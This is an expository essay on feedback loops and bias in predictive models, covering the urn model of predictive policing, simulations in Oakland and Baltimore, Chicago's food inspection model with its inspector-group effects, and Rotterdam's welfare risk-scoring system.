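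Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the prediction. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan (2023) uses dynamical systems theory to reach a compatible result, that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias. For inspection models, the type of target gives a first indication of which loop is involved. A finding such as a critical violation is exposed to the measurement loop because an inspector has to notice it, while an event such as a fire is exposed mainly to the prevention loop.

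### Two areas and an urn

The best-known mathematical account of a selection loop, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), models one officer and two areas, A and B. Crimes on record are represented by balls in an urn, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

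The assumptions favor the police. An officer in an area discovers crime at its true rate, without prejudice or extra zeal. The records contain only counts, and the officer chooses an area at random, with probability proportional to its count. At first, only what the officer discovers enters the records. The goal is for each area's share of visits to match its share of crime.

Even if the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits each receives in the urn model settles at a random value rather than at one half. This value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. If the urn begins with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so two identical areas can easily end up with 90 and 10 percent of the visits.

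Now suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent of the time. If the urn has equal numbers of each colour, the odds that the next new ball is red are 10 to 11, a probability of 47.6 percent, which is A's true share of crime. But as such balls accumulate, red falls below half of the urn, the officer visits A less often, and new balls are red less often. At every stage, the odds that a new ball is red are ten-elevenths of the ratio of red balls to others already in the urn. The red share can stop falling only at zero, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it tends to zero with probability 1, so in the limit all visits go to B.

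The urn can take a very long time to approach this limit, however. If it starts with 100 balls of each colour and we ignore chance fluctuations, A's share is still a third when the black balls have multiplied by 2,048 and the red ones by 1,024. That takes nearly three million visits, or almost 8,000 years at one visit a day. The process is much faster when the areas' rates differ more and when past results are dropped sooner. In simulations based on drug-use estimates for Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues gave two areas rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day and removed each ball with a probability of 1 percent a day. Within 1,000 days the urns were moving towards sending every visit to the first area, whose proportionate share of visits was 56.7 percent.

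Police also learn about crime from residents. In an extended version of the urn, residents of both areas report crimes at the true rates every day, wherever the officer is. Discoveries have a weight of w and reports a weight of 1 − w. A visit to A then adds, on average, 0.10 red balls and (1 − w) × 0.11 black ones, while a visit to B adds (1 − w) × 0.10 red balls and 0.11 black ones. The urn settles where the proportion of red among the new balls equals the proportion already present. If s is A's true share of crime, its long-run share of visits is

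x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − κs].

Here κ measures the strength of the reports relative to the strength of the feedback. Its numerator is the sum of the two reporting rates multiplied by the weight on reports, and its denominator is the difference between the two discovery rates multiplied by the weight on discoveries. In this example, κ = 21(1 − w)/w, where w is the weight on discoveries, and s = 0.476. Equal weights give κ = 21 and x = 0.464. With 95 percent of the weight on discoveries, κ is about 1.1 and x is 0.29.

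| Weight on officers' discoveries | Area A's long-run share of visits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% (its true share of crime) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 80% | 43.0% |
| 95% | 29.0% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

Reports thus weaken the feedback loop without removing it. A modest weight on reports corrects much of the error when the two rates are close, but the error grows when the rates differ more. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, equal weights give A 27 percent of the visits instead of 33.

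### Discarding records to cancel the extra visits

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered crimes. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball from the urn and adds a new one only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's.

If x is again the red share, the urn gains a red ball only when the officer goes to A (probability x), discovers a crime there (0.10) and then draws a black ball (1 − x), which gives a combined probability of 0.10 × x(1 − x). By the same reasoning, the probability of gaining a black ball is 0.11 × x(1 − x). Since x(1 − x) appears in both, red and black balls are added in the ratio of 10 to 11 whatever the urn contains, and its contents move towards the true ratio. If 90 percent of visits go to A, the police discard 90 percent of their discoveries in A and 10 percent of those in B, which exactly offsets the additional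 visits to A. The police don't need to filter residents' reports this way because the reports don't depend on where the officer went.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, a method from survey statistics, wastes less data because it keeps every record and weights it by the inverse of its chance of selection. Under the discarding rule, a police force that split its visits 90 to 10 between two areas with equal crime rates would keep only 18 percent of its discoveries. But discarding has the practical advantage that police can filter the data going into a commercial program without changing the program. Ensign and colleagues tried this with PredPol's published algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right value without the filter, whereas with it the share still fluctuated a lot, but around the right value.

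Both methods require every area to have some chance of a visit. If an agency always inspects only the 200 highest-scoring places, the one ranked 201st has no chance, and weighting can't make up for its missing record. A few random inspections would provide records for such places. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests using experts' consistent decisions to augment the data when there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise. In an inspection office, that could mean assuming that restaurants every inspector skips are safe. This would save visits, but if the inspectors skip those restaurants out of shared habit, the model would learn to treat them as safe whether or not they are.

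### Simulated patrols in Oakland and Baltimore

The Oakland figures came from an earlier study, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which examined how PredPol's algorithm would have directed the city's police if they had used it against drug crime. Nobody has a complete record of drug crime, so Lum and Isaac estimated it from a national health survey and a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere. Most residents of those areas were non-white and had low incomes.

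Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have directed extra policing at Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. This run included no feedback, so the disparity came from the existing records. In a second run, they assumed officers would record 20 percent more crime in every targeted square and fed the additional crimes back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

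The second run simulates a measurement loop, and its 20 percent figure is an assumption. The run shows how the algorithm responds to additional records, but not how many records real patrols would add. Lum answers several critics in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Some object that people don't always take drugs where they live. One reply is that the feedback result doesn't need accurate estimates of drug use. Others object that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime, and Lum replies that the study used drug crime because an independent survey was available for comparison. Both replies are fair with respect to the mechanism. But drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so they resemble the urn without residents' reports more closely than burglary does, and the loop is probably stronger for them than for most of the crimes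 PredPol was sold to predict.

Whether an algorithm makes matters worse also depends on what it replaces. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared the PredPol algorithm with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime is densest. They simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. Feedback appeared with both methods, including in runs where residents reported 40 percent of crimes. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight combinations, and in five it had the smallest racial gap in average police share.

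Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period. Their detailed results are more mixed. In five settings, the racial gap in police share grew fastest with a hot-spot map based on the latest month of data. In some runs the additional patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods, the reverse of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as the true ones, so it can't detect bias already in the records.

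### From patrols to inspections

Inspectors file a report even when they find nothing. This avoids a fault of the urn model, in which a patrol that finds nothing adds no ball, so an area's count grows with the number of visits. Models like Chicago's use the negative results as labels, so they estimate violations per visit, not total violations. If the true rates were 10 percent in area A and 11 percent in area B, an agency that made 9,000 visits to A and 1,000 to B would record about 900 and 110 violations, but would still estimate both rates correctly.

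An estimated violation rate can also get stuck because of chance in the first few inspections. Suppose the true rates are 30 percent in one district and 20 percent in another, and an agency begins with ten inspections in each. It finds one violation in the worse district and two in the better one. If it then sends every inspector to the district with the higher estimate, that estimate will stay near 20 percent, the other will stay at 10, and the agency will never return to the worse district. The chance of finding no more than one violation there in the first ten inspections is about 15 percent. Because the agency inspects where its estimates are high, it will correct overestimates but can leave underestimates in place.

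Fixed inspection cycles keep places with low scores in the training data. If an agency inspects every restaurant within the year, as Chicago's food programme aims to, a low score delays the visit but the agency still gets a label. New York's fire model doesn't need such a cycle, because its labels come from fires rather than inspections. Welfare agencies have neither safeguard, so they get labels for people with low scores only if they investigate some of them too.

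Regular inspection cycles can distort the labels, though, because the people being inspected can predict the date. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that American nursing homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival follows the same pattern. A label collected near the expected date describes the home at its best, so even inspecting every home can understate the usual danger. In their model, making the dates unpredictable increases effort as much as adding 10 percent more inspections would, with little loss of information. Scheduling inspections by risk ranking might help by making the dates less regular, provided that owners can't guess their rank.

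Visible enforcement has a similar effect on ticket checks. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of fare inspections on public transport, cites Egu and Bonnel's warning that uniformed checks may understate fare evasion because passengers avoid them. Unannounced restaurant inspections are less prone to this problem, and inspectors record a fault before the owner repairs it, so the repair doesn't erase the label. The prevention loop still operates when an owner cleans up before the inspector arrives, or keeps a kitchen clean for years for fear of a visit.

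### Residents' reports as a second source

In the urn model, crime reports weakened the feedback loop because residents of both areas reported crime at its true rate. In practice, residents of some districts can be far more likely to complain than residents of others. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which a model trained only on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes. Adding complaints to inspection records may therefore lead a model to miss problems where people seldom complain, instead of where inspectors seldom go.

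Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, tried to correct for uneven reporting in New York. They combined 9.6 million reports to 311 with about a million inspection ratings from 2021 to 2023. A neighbourhood that reports more rats than another may have more rats or just more people who call. Telling which requires inspections that the calls did not prompt, so the team removed ratings that complaints had probably triggered. For rats, it kept only inspections from weeks when inspectors had visited many buildings in the same census tract, which suggests they were working block by block.

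The model jointly estimates the true condition of each tract and how the chance of a report depends on that condition and on who lives there. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with later inspection ratings, compared with 0.10 for a version trained only on reports. For a given true condition, more reports came from tracts with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents. Much of the model's advantage over the reports-only version came from having unprompted inspections. Adding reports to a model that used only inspections improved it when inspections were scarce and the reports were informative, as they were for rats. In Washington, where every training label began with a call, Casey and colleagues had no unprompted inspections until they ran their field test.

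Reports can also reveal a change between visits. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, examined eight restaurants that Santa Clara County, California, had closed because of vermin. A score based on each restaurant's last inspection flagged none of them in advance. After the team added online reviews, the score flagged seven, on average 117 days before closure. The team counted only reviews written since the last inspection, because an inspector had already checked the conditions described in older ones. An early version included some older reviews by mistake, which overstated the warning time for one restaurant by 100 days. The sample was very small, and the team tuned the weight of the reviews on the same eight restaurants, so the method would probably do less well on new cases.

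The score also flagged two of six comparison restaurants that never closed. One of them had a follow-up inspection soon after the worrying reviews, and its inspection score later rose from 84 to 100. The reviewers may have been wrong, or the owner may have fixed a real problem before the county could record it. Either way, the label is "not closed", and a model trained on it would learn to give such reviews less weight. Bhat and colleagues propose sending inspectors to some flagged restaurants, withholding the flag for others, and comparing what the inspectors find.

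## Independent re-analyses of food inspection models

Chicago published the data and code behind its food inspection model, and two university teams later used them to check the city's claims. They found that the risk scores depended more on the inspector than on anything in the restaurant's record. Berger-Wolf, Howell and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in (Un)fairness of the Retail Food Safety Inspection Process* and knew of no other place that had linked such predictions to its inspection schedule.

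### The model and the city's own test

*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) describes a logistic regression fitted to 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. The label is 1 if the inspector cited at least one of 14 critical violations, which happened in 14.1 percent of the training inspections. The label treats all 14 violations equally, although they differ greatly in frequency. In routine inspections between January 2010 and June 2018, inspectors cited food at the wrong temperature 4,418 times but the rule on staff with infections only eight times.

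Ten of the model's 16 predictors describe the restaurant and its surroundings. They cover critical and serious violations at the last inspection, the time since that inspection, the age of the business licence, alcohol and tobacco licences, the temperature, and nearby burglaries, sanitation complaints and requests for garbage carts. The other six indicate which of six groups the inspector belongs to.

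To test the model, the City of Chicago used 1,637 inspections that it had carried out in its normal order in September and October 2014. The city reports that 258 of them found a critical violation, and that 141 of those (55 percent) came in the first half of the period. In November, according to the city's project slides, *Food Inspections*, analysts scored the same inspections and reordered them on paper from highest score to lowest. The first half of the new list contained 178 of the 258 (69 percent). In that order, inspectors would have found critical violations an average of 7.4 days earlier.

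At a steady pace of work, a perfect ranking would have put all 258 violations in the first nine or ten days and found them about 24 days earlier on average, so the model achieved roughly a third of the possible improvement. It also delayed some discoveries. The change in discovery date had a standard deviation of 25 days, so if the changes followed a bell curve, inspectors using the model would have reached about 38 percent of the violations later than they actually did.

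No inspector followed the model's order during this test, although Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* reported that the riskiest restaurants "were inspected first over a two-month period". The test moved visits to new dates on paper, which assumes that inspectors would have found the same violations on those dates. Kannan and colleagues doubt this, especially for food temperature, because inspectors cited two temperature-related violations more often in summer. Both violations were still associated with warmer months when the team examined 8,783 inspections of the 51 most common restaurant chains and allowed for differences between chains. A fridge that cannot keep food cold enough in early September may do so in late October. The resulting error could favour the model or count against it, and its size would become clear only if inspectors worked in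 the new order.

### Hit rates after January 2015

The health department began using the model in January 2015, according to Kannan and colleagues. The department's director of food protection weighs the scores against other knowledge and practical constraints when drawing up the schedule. The City of Chicago's *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (2015) adds that the department uses the model to prioritize among its highest-risk establishments. The real schedule therefore probably differed from the simulated one.

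Kannan and colleagues looked for the model's effect in 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 inspections prompted by complaints. They reasoned that if the model helped inspectors reach bad kitchens sooner, complaint inspections should find violations no more often than before. After January 2015, hit rates in routine inspections rose for five of the 14 critical violations and fell for one, but hit rates also rose in complaint inspections.

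The model only schedules routine inspections, so something else probably raised both rates. Kannan and colleagues suggest that some restaurants had opened and others had closed, or that better training had made inspectors stricter. Health department staff told them that the inspection programme had changed after feedback from the state. A model that only reorders visits should barely affect the yearly hit rate, however well it works, so none of this shows that the model failed. But if inspectors did become stricter, the same kitchen was more likely to get a citation in 2016 than in 2013, and the label no longer meant the same thing.

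Kannan and colleagues think the risk of a feedback loop is low because inspectors eventually visit every establishment. That protection depends on inspectors finishing the list, which they have not always done. PBS's *Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media* reported that a 2012 state review found the city out of compliance with the state's inspection requirements. Inspectors don't see the scores, but Kannan and colleagues point out that inspectors might notice when a restaurant is scheduled early and look harder, which would create a measurement loop.

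### Six groups of inspectors

The city's analysts found that the inspector's identity helped predict the result. To avoid publishing names, they sorted the inspectors into six groups by their weight in the full model and named the groups after the city's rail lines.

| Inspector group | Training inspections | Hit rate | Weight in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 1.555 |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 0.950 |
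| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 0.202 |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | −0.244 |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | −0.697 |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | −1.306 |

These weights are much larger than most of the others. In a logistic regression, the weights add up to the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of a violation divided by the probability of none. A difference of *d* between two totals therefore multiplies the odds by e to the power *d*. A past critical violation has a weight of 0.427 and a past serious violation 0.302, so a restaurant with both has about 2.1 times the odds of one with neither. Replacing a Brown inspector with a Purple one multiplies the odds by 17.5.

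Of two otherwise identical restaurants, one has a clean record and a Purple inspector, for a total of 1.555. The other had both critical and serious violations at its last inspection but has a Brown inspector, for a total of 0.427 + 0.302 − 1.306 = −0.577. The difference is 2.132, and e to the power 2.132 is 8.4, so the model gives the restaurant with the clean record 8.4 times the odds of a critical violation. If the second restaurant's predicted chance is 4 percent, the first's is 26 percent. The model also adds 0.097 for each year since the last inspection, so the second restaurant would have to go about 22 years longer without an inspection to match the first.

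Some of the other weights look smaller than they are because of their units. Temperature has a weight of only 0.005, but that is per degree Fahrenheit, so a day 60 degrees hotter counts as much as a past serious violation. Even so, no plausible temperature difference would offset the difference between Purple and Brown.

The inspector groups alone can rank inspections well. Sorting the 17,075 training inspections by group, with Purple first and Brown last, and using no information about any restaurant puts 76 percent of the inspections that found a critical violation in the first half of the list. The full model put 69 percent in the first half in the city's test. The comparison favors the groups, because the city formed them from the same training data and the test covered a different period. Still, it suggests that much of the model's success came from information about which inspectors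 write more citations.

### The last inspector or the current one

The two re-analyses disagree about which inspector's group the model uses. Kannan and colleagues say it uses the group of the inspector who last visited the restaurant. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2022) says it uses the group of the inspector who carries out the visit being predicted.

The evidence strongly suggests that the inspector variable refers to the current inspector. The City of Chicago lists "Inspector assigned" among the predictors. The guide to its code, *Food Inspections Evaluation*, explains that the code joins the data sources on keys including the inspection's ID number, which would naturally link each inspection to the person who carried it out.

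The results support the same conclusion. Most restaurants in the data received visits from more than one group. If the model used the previous inspector's group, the gap between groups should shrink at these restaurants, because a different inspector often decided whether to write the citation. In the 2021 version of their paper, Singh and colleagues report hit rates at these restaurants of 40.2 percent for Purple and 2.5 percent for Brown, nearly the same as the 40.8 and 2.5 percent across all restaurants.

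Both descriptions could still be right at different stages. The city's slides show that the model also uses inspector data when it scores restaurants for future visits, but the director already has the scores when drawing up the schedule. An analyst scoring a restaurant before an inspector had been assigned to it might well have entered the last inspector's group.

The answer affects how much of the 7.4-day gain could be real. The test data contained 99 Purple inspections, and the model put all of them among the first 234 of the 1,637. If Purple inspectors had to make these visits themselves, they would have had to do two months' work in about nine days, seven times their usual pace, while many of their colleagues waited. Singh and colleagues warn that efficiency gains calculated without accounting for such limits may be illusory. If the city had given the visits to other inspectors instead,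 they might not have issued many of the citations.

### Strict inspectors or dirty kitchens

Purple inspectors might find more critical violations because they visit worse restaurants, rather than because they apply different standards. To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues looked at restaurants that inspectors from different groups had visited in turn. When a Brown inspector went first and a Purple one second, it was much more common for only the Purple inspector to find a critical violation than for only the Brown inspector to find one. Purple inspectors also found more when they went first. The difference grew steadily with the gap between two groups' overall violation rates.

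The pattern held whichever group inspected first, so a general improvement or decline in the restaurants can't explain it. Differences between the groups' restaurants can't explain it either, because each comparison uses two inspections of the same restaurant. The check isn't perfect, since the city didn't assign inspectors at random and a kitchen can change between visits. But it seems unlikely that restaurants happened to get worse whenever a Purple inspector was due.

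Inspection results also vary by inspector outside Chicago. Kannan and colleagues cite a study of 167,574 restaurant inspections in Tennessee, where results varied widely among 190 inspectors who had each done at least 100. They also cite a Massachusetts state audit that found inspectors interpreted standard violations differently. In Florida, Jin and Lee found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported more violations, which suggests that a single inspector's strictness may also vary.

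The model is therefore partly predicting how strict the inspector is. In a hypothetical example, two inspectors each visit 1,000 kitchens, of which 200 are dangerous. The strict one cites 160 of the dangerous kitchens and 240 of the safe ones, for a hit rate of 40 percent. The lenient one cites 12 of each, for a hit rate of 2.4 percent. Among the kitchens with no citation, 7 percent of the strict inspector's are dangerous, compared with 19 percent of the lenient inspector's. The risk implied by a label of 0 therefore depends on who recorded it. Singh and colleagues think it likely that some Brown restaurants without a critical violation deserve more scrutiny than many Purple restaurants with one.

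They add that a low hit rate does not necessarily mean that an inspector overlooks problems. Inspectors can explain a rule or help the owner fix a fault on the spot instead of writing a citation. A kitchen inspected this way might be just as safe, but the model's training data would record no violation.

### Longer waits in the west and southwest

Inspectors tend to work in particular parts of the city, so a ranking that favours certain inspectors also favours certain neighbourhoods. Purple inspectors did 98 percent of their work in the Central, North and Far North regions, while brown inspectors did 80 percent of theirs in the Northwest, West, Southwest and Far Southwest. If each inspector cited at their own group's average rate in every region, the hit rate would be about 18 percent in the North and 8.5 percent in the Northwest, even if the kitchens were equally clean.

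Singh and colleagues repeated the city's simulation over 16 periods of 60 days and divided the results among nine regions. In the order inspectors had actually followed, they took about equally long to find critical violations in all nine regions. In the model's order, they would have found them sooner than the city's average in four regions and later in five, including two where they would have been at least ten days later. Berger-Wolf and colleagues note that in several regions, inspectors would have found violations later than if the city had never used the model.

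Waits for all inspections, whether or not they found a violation, showed a similar pattern. The model mostly moved whole regions earlier or later in the schedule rather than picking out the worst restaurants in each. Singh and colleagues found only small differences by race and income, but they are unsure whether the schedule was fair in those respects or their measure was too crude. They had treated nearby residents as a restaurant's customers, which is a rough approximation, especially in a city centre.

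### Reordering within each group

Singh and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of retraining the model without the six inspector-group variables. The gap between groups shrank, but Purple inspections still came first and Brown ones last, and results for the regions did not clearly improve. The remaining predictors are correlated with the inspector's group, so the model can still partly infer that group. For instance, a past critical violation may reflect the inspector who recorded it as much as the kitchen.

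They also tried three existing methods for training fairer models. One limits how closely the predictions may vary with the inspector's group, and it brought the Brown group's waits almost exactly to the average. Another accepts only two groups, so the team had to merge the three strictest into one and the three most lenient into the other, which meant the model could still put Purple ahead of Orange. The third combines several models at random to protect groups that nobody has specified in advance. All three helped, but substantial differences between regions remained.

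The team had more success when it left the city's model alone and changed how the scores were used. One approach kept the inspector group in the model during training but ignored it when scoring. This is well justified because including inspectors in training lets the model at least partly separate their strictness from the restaurants' condition. The city's mistake was to let that strictness affect how it ranked visits. Scoring without the group reduced the gap about as much as the better retraining methods, but the Purple group still came first.

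The other approach was to reorder visits only within each group. Suppose Purple inspectors have visits on the 1st, 10th and 20th of the month, and Brown inspectors on the 2nd, 11th and 21st. The scores determine which Purple restaurant gets the visit on the 1st and which Brown restaurant gets the one on the 2nd, but no Purple restaurant can take a Brown date. Higher scores for Purple restaurants therefore can't delay visits to Brown restaurants. This almost eliminated the differences between the Purple and Brown groups and closed the gap between the North and Northwest regions.

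Reordering within groups gave up some of the average reduction in waiting time, but it balanced speed and equal treatment of the regions better than any of the retrained models. It is also more realistic because each group makes the same number of visits each day as before, though the method still ignores travel time. A department whose inspectors all work every day could not have achieved all of the speed that the original ranking seemed to offer.

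Ranking within groups doesn't fix the target. Brown inspectors record so few critical violations that the model can learn little from their visits, and Singh and colleagues ask what better proxy a city could use for them. One option they raise is to estimate the probability of a violation independently of the inspector, much as search engines estimate the probability of a click on an advertisement independently of its position on the page. That would put all the labels on a common scale, but they would still measure violations.

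### The food code of July 2018

On July 1, 2018, Chicago inspectors began enforcing parts of the US Food and Drug Administration's 2017 model food code, according to the Chicago Department of Public Health's *Food Code Rules Update*. The department's *Chicago Food Code Major Changes* explains that critical violations became "priority" violations and serious ones became "priority foundation" violations. The lowest class is now "core" violations, such as badly maintained walls, which do not by themselves lead to a follow-up visit.

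The numbering of violations changed along with the names. The city's slides define the model's target as any violation numbered 1 to 14, but the new checklist, published in the City of Chicago's *Understand Health Code Requirements for Food Establishments*, starts with whether a person in charge is present. A program that still treated items 1 to 14 as critical would keep producing scores, but for a different target. City staff evidently anticipated this problem. GitHub's *Updating to match private code development*, the release notes for the public code, mentions separating the step that reads violations from the step that classifies them, which would be useful for "the new inspection format".

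Retraining the model on the new labels alone would have taken time. Kannan and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that only one year of results was available and that some restaurants are inspected only every year or two. They recommended matching each old violation to its nearest new equivalent, so that the city could train the model on the older inspections and check it on the latest year. They also expected the new form to make records more consistent, because inspectors must now explicitly mark each item as in or out of compliance.

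It is unclear whether Chicago still uses the model. Kannan and colleagues described it as current policy in 2019. The public code was last changed on April 15, 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The city kept a separate private version, so the lack of public updates is weak evidence that it retired the model. But without those updates, outsiders can't check whether the city ever adapted the target to the new food code.

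### Whether violations predict illness

The model predicts citations, and the evidence that inspection results also predict illness is mixed. Singh and colleagues summarize three studies. In King County, which includes Seattle, restaurants with low inspection scores were more likely to have outbreaks. A study in Miami-Dade County, Florida, found no correlation between scores and outbreaks. The third, in Tennessee, found that the restaurants where outbreaks occurred didn't match the criteria for a high-risk restaurant.

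None of these studies tested Chicago's target, and outbreaks are a small and unusual part of all food poisoning. The Seattle result shows that a link can exist. The null result from Miami-Dade could mean that violations there had little to do with illness, but inconsistent inspectors could also have hidden a real link. In the example above with two imaginary inspectors, a kitchen cited by the strict inspector is six times as likely to be dangerous as one that inspector passed, but the ratio between cited and uncited kitchens falls to 2.8 when the two inspectors' records are combined. Successful inspections would further weaken the correlation between violations and illness, because owners repair the faults that inspectors find.

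These studies leave Chicago's choice of target plausible but unproven. Berger-Wolf and colleagues suggest using surveillance of foodborne outbreaks as a separate measure of whether inspections work. Even a large city may have too few outbreaks to train a model, but it could periodically check whether the restaurants involved had received high risk scores beforehand.

### Yelp reviews and complaints

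Boston's contest used Yelp reviews as its main source of predictors, and diners' reports do seem closer to the public goal than an inspector's citations. Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho questioned the value of consumer reviews in their 2019 re-analysis, *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* Singh and colleagues report that Altenburger and Ho found that adding Yelp data did not improve the prediction of inspection scores.

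Reviews may still contain information about hygiene. A review that mentions a dirty kitchen adds nothing to a prediction if the restaurant's past inspections already point to the same problem. A review might also describe a real problem that inspectors don't cite, and a test against inspection scores would not measure that. But an agency deciding whether to buy or process review data needs to know whether the data would improve predictions made from the records it already has.

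A second concern is that complaints reflect consumers' biases. Berger-Wolf and colleagues cite Altenburger and Ho's *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* (2019) for this point. Kannan and colleagues also mention research outside Chicago in which residents were more likely to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food.

A model can pass such a bias on even if cuisine is not one of its inputs. Suppose a city has 100 restaurants of each of two cuisines, and 20 of each have a serious fault. Diners complain about half of the faulty restaurants in each group, but also about 4 of the 80 sound restaurants serving the first cuisine and 12 of the 80 serving the second. Of the 36 restaurants with complaints, 20 have a fault, so a model that uses only complaints gives each of them a score of 56 percent. The true figure is 71 percent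 for the first cuisine and 45 percent for the second. Inspectors would then visit too many restaurants serving the second cuisine, even though the model was trained on accurate inspection results.

Chicago avoided part of this problem by training only on routine inspections, excluding those that followed complaints. The model still used sanitation complaints from the surrounding area as a predictor, but their weight was small. The city's inspectors were a larger source of distortion.

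## The Rotterdam welfare model, reconstructed from its files

Unlike Chicago, which published its model for anyone to examine, Rotterdam opened its files only after journalists had spent nearly two years asking for them. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, wanted the training data, code and model file behind a system that scores welfare recipients, and it sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code. The city also handed over the list of inputs, its own evaluations of the model and its data scientists' handbook. Faced with possible court action, it released the model file too, which allowed the journalists to compute scores themselves.

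The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input's distribution instead. The web file that drew the charts also contained the underlying records of 12,707 people the city had investigated, without their names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam confirmed this was a mistake. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, Lighthouse decided to use the records and delete them after publication. The records included each person's inputs but not the labels, so the journalists couldn't see whose benefits the city had found to be unlawful.

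Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are far less forthcoming than Rotterdam. Rotterdam's model is unusually well documented because of the city's openness and an accident, and it may not be typical of such systems.

### Five hundred trees and a ranked list

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, which went into use in 2017. The city took over development the following year. The journalists obtained the version from 2020 and 2021, which had 315 inputs, including age, sex, district, housemates, the length of a person's last relationship and the number of emails the person had sent the city. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), written jointly with Lighthouse, counts 54 inputs based on caseworkers' subjective assessments. One recorded only whether the caseworker had written a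 general comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

The model was a *gradient boosting machine*, which combines many decision trees, in this case 500. A decision tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this person a woman?", and gives the same value to everyone who ends up on the same branch. Each of Rotterdam's trees had up to nine questions. The program fitted the trees one after another, each to the errors left by the earlier ones. To score a person, the model added up their values from all 500 trees and converted the total into a number between 0 and 1.

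An outsider can look up the weight of each predictor in Chicago's logistic regression, but a boosted model has no such weights because the effect of one answer depends on the others. If a tree splits on having children only in the branch for women, having children changes the value that tree gives a woman but not a man. To learn how a characteristic affects the scores, an analyst has to run the model on people with and without it.

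Officials ranked all of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by score and, from 2017 to 2021, investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring ones each year. The journalists counted a person as high-risk if their score was in the top tenth, the cut-off Rotterdam used in its own code. That group was about 3,000 people, roughly three times the number investigated each year, though officials could reach further down the list by skipping people they had recently investigated.

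### One label for mistakes and fraud

Each label was a yes or no for "illegality", which according to Lighthouse covered both deliberate and unintentional breaches of the law. Rotterdam attributes many breaches to a rule that recipients must immediately report even small changes in their finances or living situation, through a process many don't understand. WIRED argues that merging mistakes and fraud made the model poor at predicting either. That is plausible, since people who misread a form may have little in common with people who hide income, but testing it would require labels that separate mistakes from fraud.

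Fraud was probably a small part of what the label recorded. The city found some illegality among about 21 percent of the recipients it picked at random. According to Lighthouse, some national audit offices estimate welfare fraud at 0.2 to 0.4 percent of spending. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of recipients in Rotterdam and the second is a share of spending across whole countries, but a gap that wide is hard to explain unless many of the breaches were small or unintended.

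The city's stated aim makes the broad label look more reasonable. The city told Lighthouse that it wanted to discover changes quickly and adjust benefits, so that people would not receive too much or too little for too long. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter from the city's executive to the council, adds that a re-examination is a periodic interview, not a fraud investigation, and that it mostly turns up mistakes to correct. If the public goal is to correct payments early, it is appropriate for the target to include honest mistakes.

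The yes-or-no label still fits the goal of early correction badly in other respects. An error of 10 euros that began last month gets the same label as an error of 500 euros a month that began two years ago, although the second has done far more harm. The label also doesn't separate people who received too much from people who received too little. A model for early correction might instead predict the size or duration of the error.

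The city has also described the purpose differently. Tweede Kamer (2021), a written answer to members of the Dutch parliament, gives the project's name as "Analytics Uitkeringsfraude" (benefit-fraud analytics). It relays the city's position that the model estimated the risk of fraud rather than detecting it, and also that it estimated the chance that something was wrong with the lawfulness of a benefit. These are different targets, and only the second matches the labels.

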